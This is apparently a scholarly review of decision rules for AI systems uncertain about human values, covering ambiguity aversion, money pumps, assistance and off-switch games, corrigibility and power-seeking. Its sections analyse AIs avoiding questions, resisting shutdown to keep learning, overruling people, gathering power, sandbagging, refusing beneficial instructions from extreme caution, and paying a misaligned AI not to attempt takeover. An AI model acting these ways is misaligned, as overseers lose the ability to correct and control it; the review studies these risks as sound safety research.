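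Now someone tells the AI that V3 is false. It updates each of its admissible credences by Bayes' rule, and its credence in V1 can now be anything from 1/3 to 1. Project 1 is worth at least 3.33, while project 2 might be worth nothing, so the AI switches to project 1. Project 2 had been safe because less credence in V2 meant more in V3, but ruling out V3 removed that protection.

If the AI can foresee this, it knows that asking about V3 will lead it to back project 1, which it currently values at 3.33. If it doesn't ask, it will back project 2, which it values at 6.67. It would therefore give up as much as 3.33 points to avoid learning whether V3 is true. An expected value maximizer that updates its credences by Bayes' rule would never give up points to avoid such an answer.

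Narrowing the set of credences reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the credence in V2 lies within 0.05 of 1/3, the AI still switches, and it would give up as much as 0.5 points to avoid learning the information.

This is a serious defect in an AI whose designers want it to ask people what they value. The AI would still give up as many as 3.33 points to learn exactly which hypothesis is right, because it could then score 10 for certain. But people rarely give complete answers about their values, and partial answers cause the problem. The AI might look for reasons not to ask, or arrange its work so that the question never comes up.

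The smooth rule deals better with answers that are certain. If it applies φ to the score under each value hypothesis, ruling out a hypothesis just removes one term from the sum. Unreliable answers are harder for it to handle. Suppose an agent has equal credence in two hypotheses and can choose (10, 0), (0, 10) or (7, 7). It can first ask a person whose answer is right 80 percent of the time. Following the answer has an expected score of 8 under both hypotheses. With a square-root φ, this plan is worth 2.83, compared with 2.65 for (7, 7). But once the agent has the answer, its credence in the hypothesis the person named is 0.8, and the matching option is worth only 2.53. The agent takes (7, 7) instead, although following the answer would have done better on average under both hypotheses. An agent that foresees this won't ask if asking lowers its score even slightly.

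A maxmin agent that starts with every credence from 0 to 1 learns nothing from such an answer. Bayes' rule changes each credence, but the updated credences still cover the whole range.

### The 2009 exchange

Economists had known for years that aversion to ambiguity leads to such reversals. Al-Najjar and Weinstein set out their examples in a 2008 draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, and argued in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009) that these reversals discredit the whole approach. They use Gilboa and Schmeidler's test of rationality, under which a choice is rational for someone if she wouldn't regret it after seeing an analysis of the decision that contains no new information. They think people who make the usual choices about Ellsberg's urn should be embarrassed by what those choices imply over time.

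An AI that keeps to its initial plan can let sunk costs determine its choice. Suppose the AI in the example gets nothing under V3 unless it first gives up points for a safeguard, which raises its score under V3 to 10. It then learns whether V3 is true and, if not, chooses between the projects. If the safeguard takes 3 points, the best initial plan is to get it and back project 2, which is worth 3.67. If it takes more than 3.33 points, the best plan is to skip it and back project 1, which is worth 3.33. An AI that keeps to its plan will therefore back project 2 if it got the safeguard and project 1 if it didn't, even though the safeguard is useless once the AI knows that V3 is false and the remaining choice is the same in both cases.

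An AI that doesn't keep to its plan can end up with a dominated result. Suppose it can commit to project 1 for free or pay a small fee to decide later. A naive agent, which doesn't foresee its own change of mind, pays the fee because it intends to back project 2. It then learns that V3 is false and backs project 1, which it could have done for free. A sophisticated agent foresees the switch and avoids the fee, but it will also pay to avoid information.

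Al-Najjar and Weinstein see no good reason for that kind of commitment. A player in a game may commit to influence an opponent, and a smoker may throw away cigarettes because craving is a physical fact. But in their view, an attitude to ambiguity is part of a model the agent built to help it think, and the agent can change the model if it dislikes the results.

Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replied that they were presenting their own tastes as a standard of rationality. His title refers to three things that a theory might offer:

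- freedom to represent any attitude to ambiguity
- dynamic consistency
- consequentialism, which means that a later choice depends only on what can still happen

Expected utility has the last two properties because it follows the sure-thing principle, under which outcomes that two options share can't affect the choice between them. The usual choices about Ellsberg's urn violate that principle, so anyone who allows those choices must give up at least part of one of those two properties. Siniscalchi gives up dynamic consistency and relies on sophisticated choice. He agrees with the critics that naive choice is irrational.

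He also denies that the agent dislikes information. If it could bind itself to a complete plan, asking about V3 and then backing project 2 would be worth 6.67, the same as not asking. Information can't hurt an agent with that ability, because the agent can always commit to ignoring it. The AI that refuses to ask gives up information to keep control of its later choice.

Siniscalchi adds that information has no value in the critics' example, even with commitment, because it makes no new result possible. In his variant, project 2 no longer earns points automatically under V3, but an AI that learns V3 is true can still choose project 1 and get the 10 points. With commitment, learning whether V3 is true raises the value of the best plan from 3.33 to 6.67. Without commitment, the AI ends up backing project 1 whatever it learns, so the information has no value but does no harm.

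Siniscalchi's reply explains the behaviour but doesn't make it more acceptable to a designer, who needs the AI to ask regardless of why it is reluctant. The reply does suggest giving the AI a way to commit to its plan as a remedy.

The critics also tried to explain why people dislike ambiguous bets. Outside the laboratory, someone who offers a bet often knows more about the odds or can influence them, so it makes sense to be wary. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people wrongly apply this wariness to urns that nobody can manipulate. They cite an experiment by Yoram Halevy, in which 96 percent of participants who could correctly combine the probabilities of a two-stage lottery were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95 percent of those who couldn't were averse to it. Siniscalchi finds it hard to believe that so many participants, in several countries, were all misapplying a rule of thumb. If the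 critics are right, the urn choices are poor evidence that an AI should avoid ambiguity for its own sake. An AI would still have a reason to be cautious if people were trying to mislead it about its values, because they could manipulate its odds.

Other replies appeared in the same issue of *Economics and Philosophy*. Mukerji (2009), in *Foundations of Ambiguity and Economic Modelling*, pointed out that many of the main arguments don't apply to quite a few of the newer models. Nehring agreed that ambiguity aversion has no convincing defence as a taste, but suggested the difficulties might be real features of coping with ambiguity that people have to get used to. He started from incomplete rankings like Bewley's, which avoid the inconsistency because the agent can update every credence in its set without reversing a ranking. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein credited Bewley,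 Gilboa and Schmeidler with a lasting contribution, since Bayesian methods don't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how an agent should form them.

### Restricting the credences or keeping the plan

Restricting the set of credences can make maxmin consistent. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that a maxmin agent can have both dynamic consistency and consequentialism if its set is rectangular. A set is rectangular if combining any admissible credence about the answer to a question with any admissible credences to hold after learning the answer always gives a result that is still in the set.

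The set of admissible credences in the V1–V3 example isn't rectangular for the question about V3. One admissible credence rules out V2 and so gives a 1/3 chance that V3 is false. Another gives V1 a 1/3 chance if V3 is false. Multiplying these two chances gives V1 a credence of 1/9, but the AI knows that V1's chance is 1/3.

If we add every such combination, the credence in V1 can be anything from 1/9 to 1. The lowest expected value of backing project 2 then falls from 6.67 to 0, while the lowest for project 1 stays at 3.33. The AI now plans to back project 1 from the start and has no reason to avoid the question, but it has become consistent only by discarding the one credence it was sure of.

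The original set is rectangular for some other questions, such as whether V1 is true. Designers would therefore need to know which questions the AI will ask, and in what order, before choosing its credences. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice shouldn't have to exclude ordinary questions that cause it trouble.

Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko later looked for a similar condition for the smooth rule, in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (2022). They studied an agent that is unsure which probability distribution is right and learns which of two events has occurred. Under some technical assumptions, the agent can have both properties in only three cases: there is no ambiguity about which event will occur, no ambiguity remains once the agent learns which one did, or φ is exponential and the agent's credences meet a further condition.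 This limits how much Mukerji's defence of newer models can help the smooth rule.

Another approach is to change how the agent updates. Hanany and Klibanoff proposed rules that discard some credences so that the initial plan stays optimal. In the safeguard example, an AI that gave up 3 points for the safeguard and learned that V3 is false drops every credence that initially gave V2 less than 1/6. The lowest expected value of each project is then 3.33, so the AI can keep backing project 2. An AI that didn't choose the safeguard keeps all its credences and backs project 1.

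Al-Najjar and Weinstein call this distorting beliefs to fit a plan. They also point out that the rule amounts to sticking to the plan, which the agent has to work out in full beforehand. A Bayesian agent can wait for the answer and then work out only what to do next, which can save a lot of computation when there are many possible answers.

Siniscalchi gives an example in which the same answer leaves one AI with precise credences and another with a wide range. 

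In that example, V1 has credence 1/3 and V2 has at most 1/3. Suppose the AI learns that V3 is false. If V3 would have paid as much as a winning bet, an AI that planned to back V2 keeps only the credences that make V1 and V2 equally likely. If V3 would have paid nothing, the best plan is to back V1, and the AI keeps the full range of credences. The two cases differ only in a payoff that is no longer possible. Siniscalchi considers this a serious drawback of securing consistency this way, since ambiguity is supposed to depend on how much information an agent has.

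### Money pumps, premise by premise

A money pump is a series of offers that an agent accepts one by one, ending up worse off for certain. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) includes one for agents that violate independence, and it works on the square-root agent from the coin example.

The agent starts with a ticket for a fair coin toss. Heads gives (9, 0) and tails gives (0, 10). Before the toss, an exploiter offers to guarantee the result in exchange for 1 point. If the agent declines and the coin lands heads, the exploiter will offer to swap (9, 0) for (0, 10). The agent would accept, since it values these at 1.50 and 1.58. It foresees that declining the guarantee means getting (0, 10) however the coin lands. With the guarantee, the toss has expected scores of 3.5 and 4, which the agent values at 1.94, more than 1.58, so it gives up the point. It could have had the same toss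 without giving up a point by declining both offers.

The argument that this makes the agent's preferences irrational has six premises:

1. If an agent strictly prefers one option to another, a small enough cost doesn't change that.
2. The agent predicts its own later choices and takes them into account.
3. A rational agent that knows which offers are coming doesn't pay for something it could keep by refusing them all.
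4. What it is rational to choose at any step depends only on what can still happen from there.
5. The series of offers is possible.
6. If some preferences force an agent to choose irrationally in a possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

The first premise is hard to dispute for the rules considered here, since the square-root agent would pay much more than a tiny fee. The second premise describes sophisticated choice. Foresight protects agents with cyclic preferences from some simpler pumps, but not from the one in Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* if the exploiter is persistent. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, later found a version that doesn't require the agent to trust its own rationality after it has made an irrational choice. The pump against violating independence doesn't require this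 trust either.

A defender of sophisticated choice can reject the third premise. On Siniscalchi's view of commitment, the agent has given up 1 point for a valuable guarantee, because without it the agent would make a choice it doesn't want to make. The critics can answer that the agent needs the guarantee only because of its own preferences. This is the same disagreement as the one about refused information, so the pump is unlikely to persuade anyone who found refusing information acceptable.

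Another of Gustafsson's pumps works on the maxmin agent in the V1–V3 example. A fair coin decides whether the agent gets (10, 0, 10) or (0, 10, 0), so it has an even chance of 10 points whichever hypothesis is right. If it gets the first, it will give up 3 points to swap it for (0, 10, 10), because the swap raises its lowest expected value by 3.33. If it gets the second, it will give up 3 points to swap it for (10, 0, 0), which gives the same increase. Together, the swaps leave its overall chance of 10 points unchanged under every hypothesis, but it has lost 3 points. An agent that foresees this will give up 2 points in advance to prevent the offers. The argument also assumes that the agent prefers losing 2 points to losing 3, all else equal.

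### Resolute choice

A resolute agent rejects the fourth premise. It adopts the best plan at the start and carries it out, even at steps where it would otherwise choose something else. In the coin case, it declines the guarantee, tosses the coin and then refuses the swap. In the V1–V3 example, it asks about V3 and backs project 2 whatever the answer is.

Gustafsson argues that this is less plausible once someone explains how it works. If the agent follows the plan while preferring, all things considered, to abandon it, it acts irrationally at that moment. If it changes its preferences to fit the plan, it escapes by giving up the preferences the argument was about. If it cares about keeping to plans for their own sake, it gives weight to a past decision whose reasons may no longer apply. A weaker version, which follows the plan only when the agent doesn't prefer to deviate, doesn't stop these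 pumps.

The agent might also make itself unable to deviate from its plan. Gustafsson replies that adopting a plan doesn't normally make it impossible to break. If the agent can bind itself, that is an extra option the original problem didn't include, and using it may have drawbacks.

These replies matter less to a designer than to a philosopher. Gustafsson wants to know whether the preferences are rational, while a designer wants a system that doesn't lose points or avoid questions. Designers can install a policy before anyone makes an offer, and software can carry it out. But a policy covers only the situations that someone foresaw. When something unexpected happens, the AI needs a new plan and has to decide whether to evaluate that plan from its original position or its current one. If it uses its current position, the reversals can return.

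### Will advanced AI avoid exploitation?

The last two premises are about possible situations, and a designer may care only about likely ones. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines the claim that very capable AI systems will act like expected utility maximizers because anything else would leave them open to money pumps. Market competition will push developers to work hard to make such systems competent, and being exploitable seems to be a form of incompetence.

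Bales doubts that this pressure will remove every weakness. An exploitable preference does harm only if someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and can make the right offers. Real exploitation usually depends on force, false information or superior knowledge, and satisfying the axioms of expected utility does not protect against those. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, yet their companies survive in competitive markets.

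The effort an AI would spend on protecting itself fully from exploitation could also go into something more useful, such as better reasoning about finance. Maximizing expected utility exactly, over a detailed description of the world, would take an impractical amount of computation. Bales concludes that the risk of being exploited will probably push advanced AI closer to maximizing expected utility, especially in the situations it meets most often, but not all the way.

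This weakens the argument from money pumps more than the argument from refused information. A money pump needs someone to make the offers, but an AI that avoids a question can lose even when no one is exploiting it. An AI that works with people will often have the chance to ask them what they want, so these losses could occur in ordinary use.

### Would a hedger rewrite itself?

Early writers on this subject argued that an AI would change its own code to remove exploitable preferences. Bales is unsure whether to expect this and describes a reason against it. An AI with cyclic preferences that builds a successor without them has to drop one of its own preferences, and the successor may then spend resources on something the original AI didn't want.

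A hedger has a similar reason not to turn itself into an expected value maximizer. In the 100-unit example, with credence 0.6 in hypothesis 1, the square-root agent values its 69/31 split at 7.2. If it became a maximizer with the same credences, it would give everything to project A, an allocation the square-root agent values at only 6. The square-root agent would do better to become an agent that carries out the split it has already chosen.

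The maxmin agent might still choose to become a maximizer with different credences. In the V1–V3 example, it wants its successor to back project 2 after learning that V3 is false. A maximizer with more credence in V2 than in V1 would do that, and wouldn't avoid finding out whether V3 is false. But the agent would have chosen those credences to produce one result, and they could cause the successor to make serious mistakes in decisions the agent hadn't foreseen.

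If (4, 4) is also available in the coin example, the agent that applies the square root to expected scores still prefers the toss, but it would switch to (4, 4) once the coin landed. If it foresees this, it would give up as much as 1 point to prevent the switch. It could do this by tossing the coin and then rewriting itself into a maximizer that is certain of whichever hypothesis the coin selects. Its designers, who wanted protection against being wrong about values, would then have a system that acts only on one randomly chosen hypothesis.

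An agent that applies the square root to final scores has no such reason to rewrite itself. It already maximizes the expected value of a single function of outcomes, so it sticks to its plans and never gives anything up to avoid information.

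## Caution that keeps expected value: concave utilities, learning and deference

An agent that maximizes the expected value of a single function can still be cautious. The function may have diminishing returns, or the agent may do better by first finding out what is valuable, or by keeping its options open until then. In each case the cautious action has the highest expected value, so defenders of expected value can accept much of the case for caution without adopting a hedging rule.

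### Aversion to risk in resources

Armstrong's corridor robot divided its time once its rewards had diminishing returns. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from a research organisation that studies advanced AI, recommends a similar curve for the resources an AI controls, such as money and computing power. Developers would train the AI to maximize, at least roughly, the expected value of

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

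Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments, and α measures its aversion to risk. The function rises quickly and then levels off just below 1, so no amount of wealth has a utility above 1.

The purpose is to make it possible to bargain with an AI that turns out to have the wrong goals. Suppose such an AI thinks it has a 50 percent chance of taking over the world, and that failure would leave it with nothing. Its developers offer to pay it to cooperate, and it thinks there is a 51 percent chance they will keep their promise. If its utility were proportional to wealth, they would have to offer about 98 percent of everything it could seize. With α = 0.01, attempting a takeover is worth at most 0.5, and an offer of x dollars is worth 0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)). The offer is worth more than the attempt once x reaches about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day if the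 AI discounts future payments at 10 percent a year. If α is 10,000 times smaller, the offer has to be about $3.94 million, which Forethought still considers affordable for a very capable system.

The bargain fails if the AI thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than its developers are to pay. Too much risk aversion can also lead the AI to steal. With α = 0.01, it prefers a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 99 percent chance of stealing $10, but with α = 0.1, which makes it more risk-averse, it would try to steal the $10.

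Forethought argues that these risk-averse AIs would still be useful. Hedge funds employ traders who are cautious with their own money, and design bonuses that encourage them to take more risk with the fund's. Developers could pay an AI in a similar way. Payment could also discourage an AI from deliberately underperforming. Suppose solving a safety problem would lower an AI's chance of a successful takeover from 50 to 49 percent. To make the work worthwhile, developers would have to promise a risk-neutral AI almost 2 percent of the universe, but $1.99 would be enough for a risk-averse one.

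An AI might learn caution from small gambles in training and not apply it to a real chance of taking over. The function also gives enormous weight to losses. In one of Forethought's examples, an AI with α = 0.01 wants blue paperclips and wants to prevent red ones. It would give up a near certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones. An AI with the same attitude to human welfare might refuse a very beneficial instruction because of a tiny risk, or even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out something worse. Forethought therefore advises against combining this function with the goal of maximizing welfare, and prefers to combine it with following instructions within set limits.

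A capable AI might also reason its way out of an attitude that makes it prefer a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 50 percent chance of the universe. Forethought expects the attitude to last, because an agent with this function satisfies the axioms of expected utility and so avoids the usual money pumps. Long-run arguments like Zhao's also fail against it, because if it would reject each of several independent gambles, it would reject the whole series too. This second defence doesn't cover gambles on value hypotheses, which aren't independent.

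### Does this replace hedging between values?

Forethought's proposal concerns risk in resources, whatever the AI values, and doesn't address how the AI should use the resources it already has. In the 100-unit example, the AI controls 100 units whichever split it chooses, so aversion to losing resources gives it no reason to prefer one split to another. At credence 0.6, it can still give everything to project A.

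To affect the split, the curve has to apply to what each project achieves. With α now measured per unit, the AI would maximize

0.6(1 − e^(−αx)) + 0.4(1 − e^(−α(100 − x)))

It then gives A about 50 + 0.2/α units, which is 70 units at α = 0.01. If α is below about 0.004, it gives A all 100 units.

Whether this counts as hedging depends on where the curve comes from. If hypothesis 1 itself implies that later units matter less, the AI is maximizing expected value. If hypothesis 1 counts every unit equally and the designer adds the curve, the AI is following the ex-post version of the smooth rule, which can choose one option over another that every hypothesis ranks higher.

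Training may blur this distinction. An AI that valued every paperclip equally, and knew how many each dollar could buy, would have no reason to be risk-averse about dollars. Forethought conjectures that training it to be risk-averse would therefore change what it values. If so, designers could change the value hypotheses when they meant only to make the AI careful with money.

### What an answer is worth

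In the 100-unit example, giving everything to A has an expected value of 60. If the AI can first ask someone who knows which hypothesis is right, it will score 100 either way. The answer is worth 40 points, so an expected value maximizer would give up anything less than 40 units to get it. If the answer will arrive in a year and waiting wastes 10 units, the AI should hold back the whole budget, because it can then expect 90, while an even split made today guarantees only 50.

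An answer has value only if it could change the AI's choice. If the person is right 80 percent of the time, following the answer has an expected value of 80, which is 20 points more than backing A regardless. If the person is right only 60 percent of the time, following the answer does no better than backing A, so asking is worth nothing. Asking is also worth less when the AI is already confident. At credence 0.95 in hypothesis 1, even a perfect answer is worth only 5 points.

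I. J. Good, a statistician, proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. Agents that hedge have no such guarantee, and some would give up points to avoid learning an answer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that real AI systems may not satisfy Good's conditions either. Exact updating can require an impractical amount of computation, and an agent that suspects it will update badly can sometimes do better by refusing free information.

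### Assistance games and the off switch

In an assistance game, a person and a robot share one utility function, but only the person knows it, so the robot can benefit from asking. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists three principles behind these games: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain about them, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero as the first scalable method for solving assistance games. AssistanceZero helped a player in the video game Minecraft when there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

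*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, which gives the person some utility U that the robot doesn't know; switch itself off, which gives 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Neth reports an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's designers, in which an AI assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. The assistant thinks U is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking at once has an expected value of 10. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18.

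When the robot expects to do good by acting, the gain from asking is the average harm that the person's veto prevents:

P(U < 0) × the average loss when U < 0

For the hotel, this is 0.4 × 20 = 8, the difference between 18 and 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always vetoes harmful actions and allows good ones, the robot never does worse by asking, and does strictly better whenever it thinks the action could be good or bad.

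The gain from asking shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident. If U could be anywhere from −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5. Neth calculates that in this case, the assistant does better to book without asking if Alice's answer is misleading more than about 1.2 percent of the time. At 2 percent, it might still listen to Alice, but it would book the hotel even if she said no.

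Ignoring the person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Milli and co-authors that when people make mistakes, an agent that acts on the preferences it has inferred can serve them better than one that obeys every instruction. But an assistant whose initial credences are badly wrong can use the same reasoning to overrule an adult.

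Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that further uncertainty makes it less effective. The loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

### When there is nothing left to learn

A robot that defers in order to learn has no reason to keep deferring once it has learned all it can. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as an objection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to the programme of Russell's research centre at Berkeley. In the post's example, an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It has a reason to ask which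 colour people like, but no reason to ask whether they want paperclips.

The problem can also arise before the AI has finished learning. Suppose that, in the 100-unit example, people know which hypothesis is right but are less efficient than the AI, so they would score 90 if they switched it off and used the budget themselves. If the AI had to act on what it knows now, it would expect 60 and would let them switch it off. But if it can stay on, watch what people do and then act, it can expect 100, so it would prefer to avoid being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In their game, the person's use of the switch is the robot's only source of information, and a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and decide for itself.

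Defenders can reply that nothing has gone wrong in this example, because the AI learned what people value and scored 10 points more than they would have. This reply works if the right hypothesis is in the AI's set and the evidence leads the AI to it. If the right hypothesis is missing, the AI will become confident in a wrong one, or in an average of several, and will treat an attempt to switch it off as a mistake.

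Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives examples in which errors in the AI's model of possible rewards remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. He recommends designs whose safety requires only that one small, checked component be right, not a whole set of credences. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an AI in an assistance game will shut down when it should if certain conditions hold, including that it knows everything the person has observed and never receives an unnecessary shutdown request. Few real situations meet both of these conditions.

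*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more basic objection that an assistance game allows for doubt about which utility function a person has but assumes that the person has one. If human values are incommensurable, more observations won't correct that assumption.

Another approach does not rely on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no agent maximizing a single stream of reward can meet five standard criteria for accepting correction in every environment of a broad class. It proposes separate reward functions in strict order of priority, with safety ahead of the task.

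### Keeping options open

An agent that expects to learn its true reward function later has a reason to avoid irreversible actions now. Suppose it has ten turns and can lock itself into one of two rooms. Each turn in the left room is worth 1 point under hypothesis 1, which has credence 0.6, and each turn in the right room is worth 1 point under hypothesis 2. Locking itself into the left room has an expected value of 6. If the agent will learn which hypothesis is true after three turns, waiting outside has an expected value of 7, so it waits. If learning takes five turns, waiting is worth only 5, so it locks itself into the left room immediately. If it could leave the left room freely, it would spend the first three turns there while waiting to learn, for an expected value of 8.8.

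Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves a general result about an agent that starts with a probability distribution over reward functions and learns the true one at a later time it can't influence. The expected value of the agent's behaviour is the reward it collects before it learns, scored by the average reward function, plus its power at the moment it learns. Turner defines power as how well the agent could do from its current state, averaged over the possible reward functions and adjusted for discounting.

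If the agent has the same chance p of learning the truth at each step, it should act as if its reward for being in state s were

R′(s) = (1 − p)R̄(s) + p E[V*(s)]

Here R̄(s) is the average reward in that state, and V*(s) is the most the agent could achieve from there once it knew the true reward function. The agent also discounts the future more heavily. If p is close to zero, it maximizes the average reward function, like any expected value maximizer with nothing more to learn about values.

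Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, compare such an agent to a taxi driver who waits between jobs near many likely customers. The same reasoning can lead an AI to accumulate resources. Suppose it can double its budget while it waits for the answer in the 100-unit example. Doing so raises its final score from 100 to 200 under either hypothesis, so it takes the extra units before it knows what to use them for. If the average reward is the same in every state, the agent has nothing else to consider before it learns the answer, so its best policy is to maximize its discounted power.

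Uncertainty about values can therefore encourage an AI to gain power. Turner warns that an agent sharing the world with people might stop them from correcting it, or move too far away for them to reach it easily. The theorem doesn't cover this danger, because it assumes that the correction arrives whatever the agent does. Maxmin and the smooth rule wouldn't prevent it either, because if doubling the budget is better under every hypothesis, there is nothing to hedge against. Risk aversion over resources could help, since with α = 0.01 an AI that already has $500 can gain less than 0.01 more utility.

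Turner also measured how well a cautious agent could recover from having the wrong objective. The agent used attainable utility preservation, a method that penalizes changes in its ability to achieve randomly generated goals. Turner gave it and an ordinary agent a new reward function after ten of twenty turns. The cautious agent scored higher for 780 of 1,000 random reward functions in an environment where an agent could irreversibly push a crate into a corner, but for only 493 in one where the danger was bumping into a person. The method penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, while the theorem rewards gains, so the results don't show how safely an agent would behave if it followed the theorem exactly.

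### Irreversible choices

Suppose a plan would permanently change the environment. It scores 50 under hypothesis 1, which has credence 0.9, and −100 under hypothesis 2, while doing nothing scores 0. The plan's expected value is 35. If the AI asks first and obeys the answer, and the person answers wrongly with probability e, the expected value is 45 − 55e. An expected value maximizer therefore asks if e is below about 18 percent. The limit for the hotel was 1.2 percent; the larger possible loss here makes asking worthwhile even when the answers are much less reliable.

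The AI has to recognize the loss, though. Neth discusses Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the AI's hypotheses give little weight to the colour of the sky, even a small doubt about people's answers could lead it to go ahead without asking.

If nobody can answer the agent's question and waiting won't help, a maximizer carries out the plan, which has an expected value of 35. An agent that uses the extreme version of maxmin does nothing, and so does one that uses the smooth rule with an exponential φ and α = 0.02. Both give up 35 points of expected value to avoid a 10 percent chance of losing 100. Learning and keeping options open can't justify that refusal, so a defender of expected value who still wants the agent to refuse would have to argue that the −100 understates the loss.

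A hedger can also benefit from waiting. If waiting is certain to reveal which hypothesis is right but wastes 10 of the 100 units, it scores 90 under both hypotheses, while any plan to act today scores at most 50 under one of them. An agent that applies maxmin or the smooth rule to whole plans therefore waits, as an expected-value maximizer would. These rules differ from expected value mainly in how they treat the uncertainty that remains when the agent has to act.

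### When every hypothesis is wrong

Asking questions gives little protection if the AI's hypotheses all omit something people value, because the AI interprets each answer as evidence for one of those hypotheses. If people protest about the omitted value, the AI may treat the protest as a mistake or as support for the closest hypothesis. Hedging across the same hypotheses can't protect the omitted value either.

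Keeping options open can do somewhat better. Turner notes that the distribution over objectives is hard to specify. But the cautious agent in the experiments used random goals and still kept its ability to pursue objectives it had never seen. For example, it avoided pushing the crate into the corner, even though its reward function didn't mention the crate. In a larger world, random goals may not cover what people care about.

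Risk aversion over resources doesn't require a list of values. It could make an AI with the wrong goals accept a modest payment instead of trying to take over, even if no one knows what those goals are. But it affects only the risks the AI will take to gain more resources, so an AI that misunderstands what its owners value can still spend the budget they gave it on the wrong things.

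## AI systems that hedge across rewards, and what tests found

Researchers have built several of these rules into AI systems and tested them, mostly in small simulated worlds. Some tests involve uncertainty about what the system's designers want. Others involve uncertainty about how the world works, so their results support hedging between values only by analogy.

### Treating a reward function as evidence

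*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies reward functions whose designers failed to anticipate something. In its example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She writes a reward function and checks it on maps of dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, which she never considered, and may drive straight into it if it follows her function literally.

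Their robot instead treats the function as evidence about what Alice wants. It assumes that she tends to write functions that lead to good behaviour on the maps she had in mind. The probability that she writes a given function is proportional to

exp(β × the true value of the behaviour that the function produces in training)

where β measures how good she is at designing rewards. The training maps had no lava, so functions that punish, ignore or reward lava would all have produced the same behaviour there. The robot therefore stays unsure which of them Alice meant.

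The robot acts on this doubt by sampling reward functions according to its credences and looking for the path whose lowest score across the sample is highest. Suppose a shortcut over unfamiliar ground is worth 8 points for the time it saves, and the ground is equally likely to be worth 20 or −20. The long way round is worth 5. An expected value maximizer takes the shortcut, which is worth 8 on average, but the robot takes the long way because the shortcut could score −12.

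Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on maps that were 5 percent lava and measured how often the robot touched any. When the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, it avoided lava reliably. It also did much better than a robot that took its reward literally when it had only 50 raw measurements of each square and no indicator for lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted the squares into dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labeled lava as the target.

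The test bears directly on hedging because the uncertainty is about what the designer values. But counting contacts with lava doesn't measure how much reward the robot loses by being cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot would also avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. In the example, it takes 5 points even if the shortcut is worth 28.

The robot's choices also depended on where zero was set on the scoring scale, as maxmin's choices do. If an option scores zero under every sampled reward function, the robot takes it unless another option scores higher under all of them. The researchers compared three reference points for setting the zero, and the average features of the training maps worked best. They expected the right reference point to vary with the situation. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, also lists comparison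 with a baseline as one way to plan cautiously.

In a preliminary comparison, the robot did better when it assumed the worst reward function separately at each step than when it assumed one worst function for the whole path. A small sample of functions may not include one that gives low scores to every dangerous terrain. Choosing the worst function at each step avoids this problem, but the robot then guards against combinations of scores that no hypothesis implies, which makes it more pessimistic than maxmin over value hypotheses.

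The method protected something Alice had forgotten only because the robot's set of reward functions included some that penalize lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if the robot saw terrain only as colour values, its set would probably contain no good approximation of the true reward.

### Protecting the worst share of hypotheses

Planning only for the worst case can make an agent too timid. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, let the designer mix caution with average performance. Their agent learns from demonstrations, forms credences over reward functions and maximizes

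λ × (average return) + (1 − λ) × (average return under the worst share of hypotheses)

The parameter α sets how much of the agent's credence the second term covers. At α = 0.95, the term covers the 5 percent on the reward hypotheses under which the agent does worst. Setting λ to 1 gives expected value maximization, and setting it to 0 means only those worst cases count.

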